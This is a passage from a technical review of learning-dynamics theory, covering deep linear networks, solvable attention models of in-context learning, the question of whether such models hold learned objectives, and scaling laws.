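Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied a network with two layers of weights, W₁ and W₂, whose output is W₂W₁x. They assumed whitened inputs, which vary equally in every direction and are uncorrelated with one another. If training lowers the squared error in small steps, the weights follow

τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(Σ − W₂W₁)

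τ dW₂/dt = (Σ − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ

Here Σ is the table of correlations between the inputs and the correct outputs, τ is a unit of time set by the learning rate, and ᵀ swaps the rows and columns of a table. Training stops when W₂W₁ equals Σ.

Any such table is a sum of modes:

Σ = s₁p₁q₁ᵀ + s₂p₂q₂ᵀ + …

Each mode links an input pattern q to an output pattern p with a strength s. The input patterns are all at right angles to one another, and so are the output patterns. Now suppose that the starting weights are small and aligned with the modes, so that each mode has its own route through the hidden layer, with a weight a on the way in and b on the way out. The modes then do not affect one another, and each follows

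τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

If a and b start out equal, they stay equal. The strength that the network has learned so far, u = ab, then obeys

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Growth is slow at first because u is tiny: the weights in each layer grow in proportion to those in the other, and both are small. Growth then speeds up, and it stops when u reaches s. The solution is an S-shaped curve,

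u(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u₀)

where u₀ is the starting value. The curve reaches half its final height at about

t = (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀)

For u₀ = 0.001, a mode of strength 3 reaches that point at 1.3τ and a mode of strength 1 at 3.5τ. The table shows how much of each mode the network has learned over time. In a network with one layer of weights, every mode follows the same curve, whatever its strength.

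| Time | Strength 3, two layers | Strength 1, two layers | Any strength, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ | 12% | 0.7% | 63% |
| 2τ | 98% | 5% | 86% |
| 3τ | 100% | 29% | 95% |
| 4τ | 100% | 75% | 98% |
| 5τ | 100% | 96% | 99% |

Smaller starting weights make the steps look sharper because they lengthen the wait before each climb without lengthening the climb itself. With u₀ at one millionth, the halfway points move to 2.5τ and 6.9τ, but the weaker mode still takes only 2.2τ to climb from 10% to 90%.

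Saxe and colleagues compared these curves with networks that started from small random weights, which are not aligned with the modes. The curves were a reasonable approximation, although the networks learned somewhat later than predicted. A network with a tanh nonlinearity behaved similarly, but Saxe and colleagues warn that this probably depends on the problem. According to Simon and colleagues, later work found that extra layers, noisier training steps and weight decay can strengthen the tendency to learn some parts of a task before others.

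### Plants and animals before canaries and salmon

The same three researchers applied the solution to how people learn about the living world. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018), the network receives the name of an item and must output its properties. A slightly modified version of their example uses a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the two animals move, the two plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own, such as flying for the canary.

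The correlation table has four modes. The first represents what all the items have in common and has a strength of 2.65. The second separates animals from plants and has a strength of 1.73. The third separates the canary from the salmon, the fourth separates the oak from the rose, and each has a strength of 1. Broader modes are stronger because more items and properties contribute to them. With u₀ = 0.001, the network is halfway to learning the common properties at 1.5τ, the difference between animals and plants at 2.2τ, and the differences within each group at 3.5τ.

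Between these steps the network makes confident mistakes. Once it has learned about animals but cannot yet tell them apart, it gives the salmon some of the canary's ability to fly. It also generalises more broadly than it will later. Suppose someone teaches it a new fact about the canary by training only the weights from the hidden layer to a new output. The formulas of Saxe and colleagues show how strongly the network then applies that fact to other items:

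| Time | "Salmon can fly" (correct: 0) | New canary fact applied to the salmon | New canary fact applied to the oak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7τ | 0.22 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| 2.6τ | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.28 |
| End of training | 0 | 0.37 | 0.14 |

A one-layer network never makes the flying-salmon mistake, because its prediction for each property moves steadily towards the correct value.

Psychologists have reported similar patterns in children. Children tend to learn broad categories before narrow ones, and they apply new facts more narrowly as they get older. They also sometimes hold false beliefs that nobody taught them, such as that worms have bones. The agreement is only qualitative, because Saxe and colleagues took these findings from earlier studies and did not fit their curves to data from children.

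People learn the name "bird" more quickly than "animal" or "robin", a well-known finding that seems to contradict the theory. Saxe and colleagues reply that naming experiments usually involve older children and adults, and that a middle level can also have the strongest modes if its categories differ sharply enough. The theory therefore predicts that networks learn strong distinctions first, and broad ones first only when they are also strong. This makes the theory harder to refute with a single example, but anyone who measures how similar the items are can calculate the order in advance.

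A category can also be too weak to learn. Saxe and colleagues considered a category of K items that share L properties, in a noisy dataset of N items and M properties. If the signal is as strong as the noise, the network can learn the category only when KL exceeds √(NM). With 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, the threshold is about 1,265, so a category of 40 items that share 40 properties is large enough, because KL is 1,600.

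### A race between pathways

Unlike real networks, a linear network cannot send different inputs through different neurons. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) adds gates, which switch parts of a linear network on or off for each input. With the gates fixed, the earlier method still works. The paper tests this on the one-digit version of XOR, which no linear network can solve. When each of the four possible inputs has its own path, the calculated loss curve closely matches that of an ordinary nonlinear network.

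Gates make the order of learning depend on reuse as well as strength. A network that must pass information from any of ten input channels to any of ten output channels could build a separate path for each of the 100 pairs or send everything through one shared hidden layer. Every pair that uses the shared layer helps to train it, so its weights grow faster, and the shared layer removes the error before the separate paths can develop.

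This race affects whether the network can handle new combinations. If training covers only a few pairs, the shared layer has little advantage and the network fails on the rest. When Saxe and colleagues trained each input with about 40% of the outputs, the network handled the pairs it had never seen. They found a similar threshold with transformed photographs and handwritten digits, using 1,600 and 10,000 pairs. However, they set the gates by hand, whereas an ordinary network has to learn which neurons to use for each input.

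### Simple statistics first

Other researchers have looked for a fixed order in ordinary nonlinear networks. They rank patterns in data by how many parts of the input each pattern involves. In images, the simplest pattern is the average brightness of each pixel, followed by how pairs of pixels vary together, and then by patterns across three or more pixels.

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, trained the image network ResNet18 on the CIFAR-10 photographs and on three imitations of them. The crudest imitation was random noise that matched the averages and pair statistics of each class, and the other two came from image generators of increasing quality. They tested every network on real photographs. For about the first 50 steps, the network trained on noise did as well as the one trained on photographs. The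 networks trained on generated images kept up for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. During those first 50 steps, the network trained on photographs had therefore learned nothing useful from them beyond averages and pair statistics.

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the design by training on real images and testing on altered ones. In one test, they changed photographs from one class so that their averages and pair statistics matched those of another class. After about 1,000 training steps, one kind of network assigned over 40% of these images to the class that had supplied the statistics, compared with the well below 10% expected from a network unaffected by the change. The effect faded with further training.

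Belrose and colleagues also tested Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters whose developers saved copies throughout training. They generated nonsense text with realistic frequencies of either single tokens or token pairs. The models' loss reached its first low point on the single-token text before it did on the pair text, with both low points between steps 64 and 256. The loss then rose until about step 1,000. After that it fell again, apparently because the models had learned to infer a text's statistics from its earlier part. The results varied very little with the random starting weights.

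These experiments do not show why networks learn simple statistics first. In the linear theory, a pattern's strength, not its complexity, determines when the network learns it. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for studying how models change during training, points out that networks may actually favour unusually frequent patterns, which may just happen to be simple in natural data. An experiment could separate the two explanations by making a complex pattern much more common than a simple one.

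### Tests on language models

*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends the linear calculation to predicting the next word. It derives the same inverse relation between a mode's strength and its learning time in a simplified model with small starting weights. The strengths depend on which words follow which contexts, and the modes for broad differences in meaning again tend to be the strongest.

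Evidence from full-sized models broadly fits this picture. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports that models' predictions come to match the statistics of longer and longer word sequences during training, though the trained models still give common words too much probability. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) examined 57 copies of the language model OLMo-7B saved during training. The model reached 80% of its final agreement with human categories in the first 10% of training.

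Frequency also matters for individual facts. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) examined how two OLMo models represented relations between pairs of things. When the two things in a relation appeared together often enough in the training text, the model was very likely to represent the relation in a simple linear form, even early in training. The linear theory would predict something like this, since things that appear together more often are more strongly correlated.

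Exactly when a model seems to learn a concept depends on how researchers detect it. *The Birth of Knowledge* (2025) found that fewer than 3% of its concept features were active during the first 1,000 steps of Pythia-12B. The share rose by 19.4 percentage points at step 5,000 and by another 17.5 between steps 10,000 and 20,000. But the researchers identified these features in the finished model, so they could have missed an early version of a concept that took a different form. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) tracked a geometric signal in the hidden representations of two Pythia models. In 11 of 12 tasks for the smaller model and 9 of 12 for the larger one, the signal peaked before the steepest improvement in what a probe could read out.

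*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) proposes that different models learn skills in a similar order, and that one could predict a new skill's learning curve from how similar its internal representation is to those of known skills. A stricter test would change how often a concept appears in the training text and check whether the learning time changes as predicted. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers seldom run such controlled experiments at realistic scale because of the cost. In its main example, a project trained three 6.9-billion-parameter models on differently filtered text and showed that filtering can remove dangerous biological knowledge, but this result is not evidence about when models learn a concept.

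### What changes the order

The formula depends on its assumptions, and small changes to them can reverse its prediction.

A weaker mode can be learned before a stronger one if it starts larger. If the mode of strength 1 starts at 0.1 instead of 0.001, it reaches its halfway point at 1.1τ, before the mode of strength 3. Pretraining could give some concepts such a head start in later fine-tuning. However, in experiments by Refinetti and colleagues, a network pretrained on another set of photographs still learned simple statistics first, though it learned faster.

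Large random starting weights remove the steps. The network is then in the lazy regime, and with whitened inputs all modes improve together, as in a one-layer network. In the neural race experiments, networks with large starting weights learned every trained pair of channels but failed on the untrained pairs. Large weights also make the hidden representations less predictable. In their work on semantic development, Saxe and colleagues found that two networks with small random starting weights ended up representing nearly the same items as similar, while two networks with large ones did not.

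Without whitening, the strength of a mode also depends on how much the input varies. Suppose one input direction has a variance of 9 and should affect the output with a weight of 0.5, while another has a variance of 1 and should have a weight of 2. Their correlations with the output are 4.5 and 2, so the network learns the smaller weight first, at 0.7τ, and the larger at 1.9τ. This calculation still assumes that the main directions of variation in the inputs line up with the modes. Otherwise, the modes interfere with one another and the formula no longer applies. Saxe and colleagues found that these directions and the modes lined up approximately for images of handwritten digits.

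The optimiser could also change the order. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. In the extreme case, every weight moves at the same speed, however large its gradient is. If each mode had its own weights, a weak mode would then finish before a strong one, because its weights would have less far to go. In a real network each weight contributes to many modes, so this does not show what Adam does in practice. Belrose and colleagues trained most of their image networks with AdamW, a version of Adam, and one with ordinary SGD. The networks learned simple statistics first with both optimisers.

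### Skills that ordinary prompts do not reveal

Experiments on image generators show that a network can learn a concept well before this is visible in its ordinary behaviour. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained a small diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise step by step, to draw circles of a requested size and colour. They trained it on images of large red, large blue and small red circles, then tested whether it could draw small blue ones, which were not in the training data.

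The order of learning depended on what Park and colleagues call the concept signal, which is how much the image changes when the concept changes. The model learned colour faster when the two colours contrasted more, and size faster when the two sizes were further apart. If size had the stronger signal, the model at first responded to a request for a small blue circle with something close to a small red one. This resembles the linear theory, although the concept signal is a property of the images, not a singular value.

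In one setting, the models from some of the five training runs began to draw small blue circles on request after about 8,000 steps, and the others never did. But all five could draw them after about 6,000 steps if the researchers exaggerated the colour in the request or added a "blue" direction to the model's internal signals. Neither method worked earlier, so the methods alone do not explain the result. The models seem to have learned to combine size and colour first, and to do so in response to ordinary requests later or not at all.

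Park and colleagues saw the same gap with photographs of faces. A model that had seen no women with hats did not produce them when prompted within 2 million training steps, but changing its internal signals made it produce them from about step 500,000. They acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simple artificial images. Even so, the face experiment shows that a test based on ordinary prompts could detect a capability long after the model acquires it, or miss it entirely.

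### Learning a concept and acting for its sake

On the represented reading of goals, a network must represent an outcome to pursue it, so it cannot have a goal involving a concept before it learns that concept. The order of learning can also affect which concepts the network uses, because a cue learned early may remove the error that would have trained the network to use a later one. For instance, *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) found that networks given several equally reliable cues relied only on the simplest.

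But two systems can learn the same concepts at the same time and act in opposite ways. Suppose two agents each use a deep linear network to score situations, and one network learns from the other's training scores with the signs flipped. Each agent would seek out the situations the other avoids. Flipping the signs turns Σ into −Σ, which has the same input patterns and strengths but output patterns of opposite sign. If the networks start from matching weights, they learn each concept at the same time, and a probe of their hidden layers would find the same information in both.

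The full solution does distinguish these two networks, because it includes the output patterns. But the theorist derives those patterns from the training scores, which in a case like CoinRun fit more than one goal. Similarly, a language model needs some representation of honesty to predict text by both honest and dishonest people, so it would learn one during pretraining whether or not it later came to value honesty.

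## What do solvable models of attention say about in-context learning?

Deep linear networks handle each input separately, so they cannot explain how a language model uses its prompt. If a prompt contains a few English sentences with their Italian translations, a large model can often translate the next sentence without its weights changing. This ability, called in-context learning, relies on the transformer's attention layers. Theorists have solved simplified versions of these layers, and some of these versions, once trained, carry out a small optimisation of their own. This makes them a natural place to look for learned objectives.

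### Attention with and without softmax

An attention layer updates each token of a text with information from the other tokens. From token i it computes a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, each by multiplying the token's list of numbers by a learned table of weights. It then adds to token j the sum

Σᵢ aᵢⱼ vᵢ, where aᵢⱼ = exp(kᵢ · qⱼ/√D) / Σₗ exp(kₗ · qⱼ/√D)

and D is the length of the queries and keys. The weights aᵢⱼ are positive and add up to 1, so token j receives an average of the values, taken mostly from tokens whose keys match its query. The step that turns the products into weights, called softmax, makes training very hard to solve. Theorists therefore often study linear attention, which uses the plain product kᵢ · qⱼ as the weight. Its output is still not a linear function of the prompt, because it multiplies a query, a key and a value, which all come from the prompt.

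### From position to meaning

Attention can select tokens by their position (for example, the previous word) or by their meaning. In *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024) calculated which of the two a single softmax attention layer should learn.

Their sentences have two tokens, each a list of d random numbers. A teacher layer mixes the two tokens, partly by a fixed table that depends only on position and partly by comparing the tokens along a hidden direction Q*. The positional part's share is ω, a number between 0 and 1. The student has one trainable direction Q, which it uses for both queries and keys. To let the student detect position, the researchers add a fixed list of numbers p to the first token and subtract it from the second. They then let d and the number of training sentences n grow without bound,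 with the ratio n/d fixed.

Two order parameters describe the result: θ, the overlap of Q with the teacher's direction Q*, and m, the overlap of Q with p. The training loss has two relevant minima, a positional one where only m is nonzero and a semantic one where only θ is nonzero. The positional minimum has the lower loss when n/d is small. Above a threshold, the semantic minimum has the lower loss, and the error on new sentences drops noticeably. The threshold is higher when the teacher is more positional. Experiments with d = 1,000 agreed well with the calculation.

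Cui and colleagues also trained a two-by-two table of weights, which can mix tokens only by position. In their main example, the table beat attention while attention was in its positional phase. Attention overtook it only with at least as much data as the semantic solution needs to take over. So attention's benefit on this task comes entirely from comparing tokens by content.

The theory locates the lowest point of the loss, but training may not end there. To reach the minima in experiments, the researchers had to start gradient descent close to p or to Q*, and starting near Q* requires knowing the teacher. From random starting weights, training reached either minimum or got stuck elsewhere. The derivation is not fully rigorous, though the researchers also checked it with replica averaging.

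Even so, θ and m identify which algorithm the layer uses, and most theories of the loss do not. More data makes the layer switch mechanisms here because one mechanism fits the teacher better than the other. In CoinRun, the two candidate goals fitted the training levels equally well, so more levels of the same kind would not have produced such a switch.

### Memorising tasks or solving new ones

Most theory of in-context learning uses linear regression. Each prompt contains pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where yᵢ = w · xᵢ plus noise, followed by a new x whose y the model must predict. The task vector w stays the same within a prompt and changes between prompts, so the model has to infer it from the examples.

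Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on prompts whose w came from a fixed set of 8-number task vectors, with up to 16 examples per prompt. They compared the transformers with two ideal strategies. The first, a memoriser, compares the examples with every w in the training set and averages those that fit. The second, ridge regression, fits a new w to the examples with a mild preference for small numbers, and is the best strategy if w could be anything.

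With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memoriser and did badly on new tasks. As the number of training tasks grew beyond that, it increasingly outperformed the memoriser on new tasks. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, training on more prompts per task moved the transformer towards memorising, while above it, more prompts moved it towards ridge regression. Weight decay lowered the threshold, and larger models had a higher one.

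The memoriser has the lowest possible training loss for any number of tasks, so the transformers that solved new tasks had not fully minimised their loss. A theory that assumed training always finds the minimum would have predicted the wrong algorithm for them.

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, solved a version of this problem. Apart from a small correction, their linear attention layer predicts

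y = x · Γβ, where β = (1/ℓ) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

Here ℓ is the number of examples in the prompt, and Γ is a table of about d² weights. The prediction is linear in Γ, so training the layer is itself a regression problem, which random matrix theory can solve. The input size d, the prompt length ℓ, the number k of training tasks and the number n of training prompts all go to infinity together, with the ratios ℓ/d, k/d and n/d² held fixed. A prompt needs about d examples to determine the d numbers in w, and the layer needs about d tasks to learn how tasks vary and about d² prompts to determine Γ.

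The error does not fall steadily as prompts are added. With very long prompts, very many tasks and noise of variance 0.01, their formula gives these errors on new tasks:

| Training prompts divided by d² | Error |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 1.01 |
| 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 1.1 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.02 |

An error of 1.01 is as bad as always answering zero. Near n = d², the layer has just enough weights to fit every prompt, including the noise, but only if those weights take extreme values. Penalising large weights flattens the error peak. Transformers with softmax also showed the peak, at a number of prompts that grew roughly as d². Lu and colleagues doubt it would appear in language models, because they rarely train on the same text twice.

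To detect memorisation, Lu and colleagues subtracted the error on training tasks from the error on new ones. With long prompts, plentiful data and little noise, the difference is close to 1 − k/d when the number of training tasks, k, is less than the task dimension, d, and close to zero when k is greater than d. With fewer than d tasks, the training set spans only k of the d possible directions, and the layer learns nothing about the rest. An ideal memoriser needs a number of tasks exponential in d before it does as well on new tasks as on old ones.

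Lu and colleagues present this as an explanation of what Raventós and colleagues saw, but the predicted and observed thresholds are far apart. For 8 dimensions, the theory predicts a transition at 8 tasks, while the transformers' threshold was above 16,000. The two thresholds seem to measure different things. The predicted one is the number of training tasks needed to cover every direction, whereas Raventós and colleagues measured the number at which a network that could memorise thousands of separate tasks stopped doing so. A single linear attention layer cannot store tasks one by one.

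The second kind of threshold may arise because a network learns to memorise and to generalise at different rates, as Nguyen and Reddy (2024) propose in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*. This fits another observation by Raventós and colleagues. When trained on about 1,000 tasks or fewer, their smaller transformers first moved closer to ridge regression and later away from it. An evaluator who tested such a model halfway through training would overestimate how well the finished model handles new tasks.

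### Why the ability appears suddenly

In-context learning often appears abruptly during training. *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) explains this for the regression task. It shows that linear attention trains exactly like a small deep linear network whose input is built from products of numbers in the prompt. Linear attention therefore learns in stages, as deep linear networks do.

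The number of stages depends on a design choice. If the query and key weights form a single table, as in many theoretical papers, the loss has one plateau and one drop. If they are separate, as in real transformers, and each attention head can compare tokens along only one direction, there is a drop for every direction in which the inputs vary. Zhang and colleagues tested inputs with variances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 along four directions, and 31 examples per prompt. Their formula gives the height of each plateau:

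| Directions learned | Loss with 31 examples | Loss with very long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0 |

The simulated losses matched these values. The time to learn a direction is inversely proportional to the square of its variance, so the last direction takes about 16 times as long as the first. The theory also shows that, on the plateau after m drops in the loss, the layer performs regression using only the m directions in which the inputs vary most. If training stops early, the model ignores the lower-variance directions, even when the answer depends on them.

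Softmax attention showed the same contrast between one drop and several. But the stages depend on the design of the heads and the optimiser. In an experiment with eight directions, heads that could compare tokens along four directions at once produced two clear plateaus instead of eight. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) applies a simplified form of Muon, a newer optimiser, to the same model and finds that all the heads learn at the same time.

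Language models also have a simpler form of in-context learning. If a name such as "Ada Quill" appears once in a text, the model can complete "Ada" with "Quill" the next time, even if it never saw the name in training. The mechanism requires two layers. In the first layer, each token copies information from the token before it, so "Quill" carries a record of "Ada". In the second, the later "Ada" attends to the token with that record and copies its content. Researchers call the unit in the second layer an induction head.

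Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, trained a two-layer network on prompts with N = 8 items, each followed by one of L = 32 possible labels. The network had to label a new item of the same class as one in the prompt. Its accuracy rose slowly and then jumped, and the induction head formed at the jump. Reddy reproduced this with a loss that has three parameters:

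loss = ln(1 + (N − 1)e^(−z) + (L − N)e^(−z′))

z = c(e^y − 1)/(e^y + 2N), z′ = c·e^y/(e^y + 2N), y = a·e^b/(e^b + N)

Here b is the strength of the copying in the first layer, a is the strength of the matching in the second, and c is how strongly the final classifier uses the result. All three start at zero. Changing a has no effect on the loss while c is zero, and changing b has no effect while a is zero, so c has to grow first. For the numbers above, the initial slope of the loss along c is just −0.044, so this phase is slow. During it, the network learns to guess one of the 8 labels in the prompt instead of any of the 32. Once c is large enough, a and b grow quickly and the loss drops.

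This explanation predicts that when every possible label appears in the prompt (L = N), guessing among the prompt's labels gains nothing and the initial slope is zero. When Reddy removed this easy strategy from a simplified network by setting L = N, four of six runs settled into a poor solution. Learning an ability can therefore depend on first learning a cruder one that the finished network no longer needs.

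The loss is a poor guide to when such a mechanism starts to form. According to *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025), the right attention pattern can develop gradually while the loss is still flat. Timing also varies between runs. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), networks that differed only in their random seed learned the parts of a synthetic task in different orders and at different times. When the researchers supplied the correct attention pattern, the networks learned the task immediately, so the difficulty was in finding the pattern. Longer prompts make the pattern harder to find, and *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that they delay the formation of induction heads.

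### Softmax, several layers and real text

Linear attention predicts softmax attention so well in these experiments partly because the inputs are Gaussian, meaning they follow a bell curve in every direction. Suppose softmax weights each input x by exp(a · x). For Gaussian inputs with mean zero and covariance Σ, the weighted average over a very long prompt is Σa, which is linear in a. *Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning* (2026) uses this fact to prove that, with infinitely long prompts of Gaussian data, a softmax head makes essentially the same predictions as a linear one. Words in a text are not Gaussian, so we can infer little about language from this agreement.

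Other recent work studies softmax attention directly. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) examines how heads come to perform different parts of the task when the relevant information is at a single location in the prompt. *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (2026) extends the regression theory to a model that writes successive estimates of w into its own context, and includes experiments on linear and softmax layers in 50 dimensions.

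The connection to real language models is weaker. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* reports related signs early in the training of Pythia and OLMo. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) gives strong evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning in small attention-only networks, where disabling the heads harms it. Its evidence for large models is mainly correlational, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the mechanism in those models as more complex.

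### A step of gradient descent inside a layer

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that a linear attention layer can train a small model on the examples in its prompt. Let the small model be y = w · x, and let its loss be half the average squared error on the N examples. Starting from w = 0, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

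w = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

and the prediction for a new input x is then

(η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

A linear attention layer computes the same sum if its keys and queries contain the inputs and its values contain the labels. Take the examples x₁ = (1, 0) with y₁ = 2, and x₂ = (0, 1) with y₂ = −1, and set η/N to 1. For the input (3, 1), the layer adds 2 × 3 and −1 × 1 to get 5. A model with w = (2, −1), which fits both examples exactly, also gives 5.

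Von Oswald and colleagues then checked whether training finds this solution. They trained a single linear layer on regression tasks with 10 examples in 10 dimensions. After a simple correction for scale, the learned weights nearly matched the constructed ones, and a layer that used the average of the two had the same loss. The trained layer and gradient descent also got worse in the same way when the inputs were larger than in training.

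Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. They matched a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at every step, which makes later steps more effective. When each input and its label were separate tokens, as they would be in text, a two-layer network learned to join them first and then perform one gradient step. Joining them is much like the copying step that an induction head depends on.

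### Is this an objective?

Von Oswald and colleagues call their trained transformers mesa-optimizers, Hubinger and colleagues' term for learned models that are themselves optimisers. Their result partly supports this description. They trained the network only to predict the next number, and it learned a procedure that can be written exactly as minimising a different loss. This inner loss covers the examples in one prompt, rather than averaging over all tasks as the training loss does. Learned optimisation is therefore possible in networks simple enough to solve.

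But the layer only adds up labels, each weighted by how similar its input is to the new one. This formula happens to equal one gradient step, though the layer never computes the inner loss or compares possible values of w. Hubinger and colleagues define optimisation in terms of an internal search, which a single layer does not obviously perform. A stack of layers that repeatedly reduces the remaining error is a better candidate for an optimiser.

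Even a deep stack would minimise an error on numbers in its prompt. A represented goal requires something that stands for an action or an outcome, and this model has nothing that does. The inner loss also changes with each prompt. If someone reverses the sign of every label, the layer fits the reversed labels just as well, so it does not steer towards the same thing across situations. Its failure on larger inputs is not goal misgeneralisation either, because its predictions just get worse.

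Pretraining can nevertheless affect what the layer does with an ambiguous prompt. The trained layer of Zhang and colleagues, given long prompts, divides each input's contribution by that input's variance in the training data. Take the coin-and-wall model again, with c and w now standing for closeness to the coin and to the wall, and suppose that in pretraining the wall's variance was 9 and the coin's was 1. In the prompt, c and w are always equal, the correct score equals both, and their average square is 0.9. The layer's score is then

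f = 0.9 c + 0.1 w

This fits the prompt perfectly and favours the coin. If the two pretraining variances had been swapped, the same prompt would have produced 0.1c + 0.9w, the wall-seeking score from the kernel example. The prompt alone therefore does not determine the goal, in the behavioural sense of the word.

### What large models may do instead

Von Oswald and colleagues expected their finding to explain only a limited part of in-context learning. Even for regression, researchers do not agree on which algorithm full transformers use. Some evidence suggests a method closer to Newton's, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. The transformers that Raventós and colleagues trained on few tasks selected among stored task vectors instead of fitting a new one.

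Ordinary prompts also require stored knowledge. If a prompt pairs France with Paris and Japan with Tokyo and then names Kenya, no induction head can copy the answer, because "Nairobi" does not appear in the prompt. Regression on the two examples would not produce it either, unless pretraining had already arranged countries and capitals so that one simple rule connects them. In such cases the model has to recognise the task and recall a fact, so the examples mostly select something it learned in pretraining. A theory of the inner loss would not explain how the model learned it.

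## What do theories of scaling laws predict?

A large language model learns too many facts and skills for a theory to describe one by one, but their combined effect on the loss is regular. The loss falls as a power of the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the amount of computation. Researchers found these relationships, called neural scaling laws, by experiment, and theorists still disagree about what determines the exponents.

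### The measured law

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters. When no other factor limited performance, the loss fell as N^(−0.076) with the number of parameters N, as D^(−0.095) with the number of training tokens D, and as C^(−0.050) with the amount of computation C. Doubling the parameters therefore lowered the loss by about 5%, while changing the network's shape had little effect.

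A pure power law eventually reaches zero, but nobody can predict text perfectly. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), trained over 400 models and fitted a formula with a floor E:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

They concluded that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed about 240 of these runs from a published graph and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their corrected formula is

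L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

For Hoffmann's own model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, this gives a loss of 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.974. Ten times the parameters and ten times the data, which takes about a hundred times the computation, would bring the loss to 1.886. That reduces the total by less than 5%, but the part above the floor by more than half.

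By 2026 researchers had refined the formula further. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that it errs by several percent when a network is very large for its data or very small for it. They added one exponent, k, which lets size and data interact:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

They fitted both versions to the lower-compute runs in a large collection called Farseer and predicted the 112 runs that used the most compute. The average error was 0.6% with the new formula and 2.3% with the old one. Marin, an open project that trains language models, published a forecast before its largest run, a model with 25 billion parameters. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the final loss came within 0.2% of the forecast, which used 1/300 as much compute as the run.

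Accurate forecasts do not settle the exponents, however. In the new formula, the loss of a very large network approaches its floor as D^(−kβ), so the exponent to compare with a theory is kβ, and likewise kα for size:

| Runs | Formula | Floor E | Size exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | No floor | 0 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, corrected | Additive | 1.82 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
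| Farseer | Additive | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Farseer | With k | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Videau and colleagues | Additive | 1.75 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Videau and colleagues | With k | 1.14 | 0.23 | 0.20 |

Fitting the same runs with a lower loss floor gives smaller exponents. Videau and colleagues explain that none of their runs came close enough to the floor to show where it is. This uncertainty makes any theory of the exponents hard to test.

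### Deriving a power law

Many theories start from the idea that a network learns the most important parts of a task first, as deep linear networks do. Suppose a task has endlessly many components, component k adds k^(−b) to the error until the network learns it, and n examples teach the first n components. The remaining error is

Σ_{k>n} k^(−b) ≈ ∫ₙ^∞ k^(−b) dk = n^(−(b−1))/(b − 1)

The sum is finite only if b is greater than 1. For b = 1.5 the error is 2/√n, which is 0.2 after 100 examples and 0.02 after 10,000, so 100 times the data cuts the error tenfold. The corrected formula's exponent of 0.35 would mean b = 1.35, and cutting the error tenfold would then take about 700 times the data.

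The result depends just as much on how many examples a component needs. Suppose instead that component k appears in the data with frequency k^(−b), and that the network can learn a component only if it appears in the training examples. Among n examples, component k appears about n·k^(−b) times, so only about the first n^(1/b) components appear at all. The error then falls as n^(−(b−1)/b). For b = 1.5, the exponent drops from 1/2 to 1/3, and 100 times the data cuts the error by a factor of only 4.6.

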